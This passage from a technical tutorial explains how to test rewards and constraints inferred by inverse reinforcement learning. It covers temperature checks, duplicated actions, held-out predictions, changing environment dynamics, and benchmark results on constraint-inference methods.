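To test inferred constraints, the observer should list the bans found at each temperature. Bans found only at high temperatures, like those on paths B and C in the three-path example, depend on how careless the observer assumes the demonstrator to be. Even a ban found at every temperature could reflect the demonstrator's habit rather than a real constraint.

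### Step 3: duplicate an action or split a path

Another test is to change the description of the task without changing the task, either by giving one action a second name or by splitting a path into two that differ only in a detail the demonstrator doesn't care about. The analyst then divides the recorded choices evenly between the copies and refits the model.

When one action is duplicated, the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models both lower its inferred reward by α log 2, or about 0.69α. That is enough to reverse a preference of 0.5α for that action, but not one of 5α.

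LESS passes this test if the copies have identical features. A uniform baseline policy can fail it, because when the observer duplicates one of two actions, the copies together get two thirds of the baseline probability instead of half, and the inferred reward still changes. To pass, the baseline has to split the original action's probability between its copies.

If the answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on this particular piece of labelling. Finding out whether the demonstrator sees two options as one requires observations like those in Bobu and colleagues' user study. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not prove a match. At the 5% level, their data could show only that the predictions of LESS were within about 16 percentage points of the true share going left, and those of the maximum-entropy model within about 28 points.

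### Step 4: compare predictions with held-out choices

One test for distortion is to fit the model to some of the demonstrations and predict the rest, one state at a time. Averages over the whole task can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much randomness at a narrow bridge and too little in an open field.

Some mismatches between the model and the data are due to chance. If the model predicts an action 80% of the time and the data contain 25 visits to that state, chance could easily produce an observed share between about 64% and 96%. Even if the model were correct, about 25 of 500 such states would fall outside that range, so a pattern of mismatches is more informative than a single one. If the model is too random wherever mistakes lose a lot of reward, a single temperature probably does not describe the demonstrator. If it predicts too many moves towards states with many available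 actions, the entropy bonus is a likely cause.

A good match with the demonstrations is weak evidence about the reward when the reward is flexible. For example, the reward α log π merely copies behaviour, yet it reproduces every frequency. Bajgar and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier method, AVRIL, on a nine-cell grid where the goal was worth 100 and an obstacle −30. AVRIL's predicted actions agreed with the demonstrations, but its estimated values stayed close to zero.

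State-by-state frequencies also don't show how one person's choices are related. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that Boltzmann rationality fails to capture how a person's actions depend on each other over time. Suppose drivers pass ten obstacles, and half of them always keep left while the other half always keep right. A model that predicts a 50% chance of keeping left at every obstacle matches all ten frequencies. But it still predicts 50% at the tenth obstacle for a driver who has kept left at the first nine, when the correct probability is 100%. The observer should therefore also check the predictions for each person, given their earlier choices.

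### Step 5: remove the entropy bonus, then change the dynamics

The final step is to train an agent on the inferred reward without an entropy bonus. In the open-area example, a soft-optimal agent with the inferred reward of −0.39 chooses the open area with odds of 8,100 to 1, the same as the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Without the bonus to cancel the error in the inferred reward, the agent takes the corridor every time, at a true loss of 9.

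If the agent's main choices stay the same, they don't depend on the entropy bonus in that environment. They may still depend on the environment itself, so the observer should then change the dynamics and train again. The single reward of 9 for going right passes every test in the original layout but sends the robot to x after the swap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found a similar failure in their grid experiments after removing the constraints.

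If the demonstrator is a real person, someone has to observe that person in the changed environment to learn what the right behaviour is. Skalse and colleagues point out that training an agent on an inferred reward takes a lot of computation, and that if the agent fails, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. Training another agent on a known reward with the same algorithm is a useful control. If that agent fails too, the inferred reward may not be at fault.

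### Measuring an inferred constraint

When the true constraint is known, as in a simulation, a researcher can score the inferred bans by precision, the share of them that are real, and recall, the share of real bans that the observer found. The researcher can also train an agent under the inferred constraint and measure how often it breaks the true one, which is the violation rate, and how much reward it earns, which shows whether the inferred constraint is too strict.

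Suppose only the centre cell of the delivery robot's grid is off limits, but the observer bans the bottom row as well. One of the four inferred bans is real, so precision is 25% and recall is 100%. The trained robot goes over the top, never breaks the rule and earns the maximum permitted reward of −4. Only the precision reveals a problem. (If some states make a later violation unavoidable, bans on those states should count as correct.)

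Violation rates from different papers are often not comparable. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports violations per step, as do Anwar and colleagues. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order and timing of events, counts a whole episode as violated if any step breaks the rule. An agent that breaks a rule once in every 1,000-step episode has a violation rate of 0.1% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

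In continuous tasks, the observer can test a learned constraint on recorded transitions. Zhang, Chou and Chiu compare the share of transitions it permits with the share the true constraint permits. On their hopping robot, CF-KKT's constraint permitted 24% and the true one 45%, so CF-KKT's was too strict. They also measure how well the learned constraint's scores separate permitted transitions from forbidden ones, because the shares could match even if it permitted the wrong transitions.

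### The constraint-inference benchmark

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on the same tasks. They added known limits to five simulated robots and to two highway tasks based on recorded German traffic. The demonstrators were trained agents that obeyed these limits, because nobody knows the exact rules that real drivers follow. The main measures were the share of trajectories with any violation and the reward collected before the first violation. These are the results for a walking robot and for a highway speed limit:

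| Method | Walker: violations | Walker: reward | Highway: violations | Highway: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial penalty | 0% | 28 | 14% | −19.3 |
| Classifier | 0% | 49 | 33% | −0.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 19% | 127 | 31% | 1.0 |
| Maximum entropy with a distribution over constraints | 7% | 93 | 24% | −0.9 |

No method performed best in every environment. On the highway, the adversarial method had the lowest violation rate but by far the lowest reward, partly because its car often left the road. On a swimming robot, it had both the fewest violations and the highest reward.

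The benchmark doesn't settle whether entropy harms constraint inference. The classifier, which does not use the maximum-entropy likelihood, had fewer violations than the plain maximum-entropy method on four of the seven tasks and more on two. But both methods train their policies with the same algorithm, which has its own entropy term.

Liu, Luo and colleagues also tested the methods with some demonstrations that violated the constraints. The plain maximum-entropy method did best, although its performance fell sharply when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. In another test, moderate noise in the environment lowered the violation rates of the classifier and the maximum-entropy method by making their learned constraints stricter.

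### When good imitation hides a wrong answer

Liu, Luo and colleagues compared inferred constraints with the true ones on four seven-by-seven grids. All the methods except the adversarial one produced policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but the constraints differed substantially from the true ones and were usually too large. Penalties on the size of the constraint had little effect. Since the classifier had this problem too, the maximum-entropy likelihood cannot be the only cause.

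Imitation scores depend only on the places that the demonstrator and the trained agent visit, so a false ban elsewhere doesn't lower them, and neither does a wrong reward that leads to the same choices. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, the reward inferred from the most far-sighted driver had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the true one, where 1 means the same direction. An agent that optimised it still achieved a normalised return of 0.86. Optimising the most accurate inferred reward, with a similarity of 0.999, gave a return of 0.94, while optimising one with a similarity of 0.94 gave 0.98, so ranking the inferred rewards by return would not have put the most accurate one first.

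Changing the environment also exposes such errors in learned constraints. *ILCL* trains new agents under its learned constraints in four to ten unseen environments per task. If something blocks the top row of the delivery robot's grid, a robot with the false ban on the bottom row has no permitted route left, while its demonstrator would take the bottom row.
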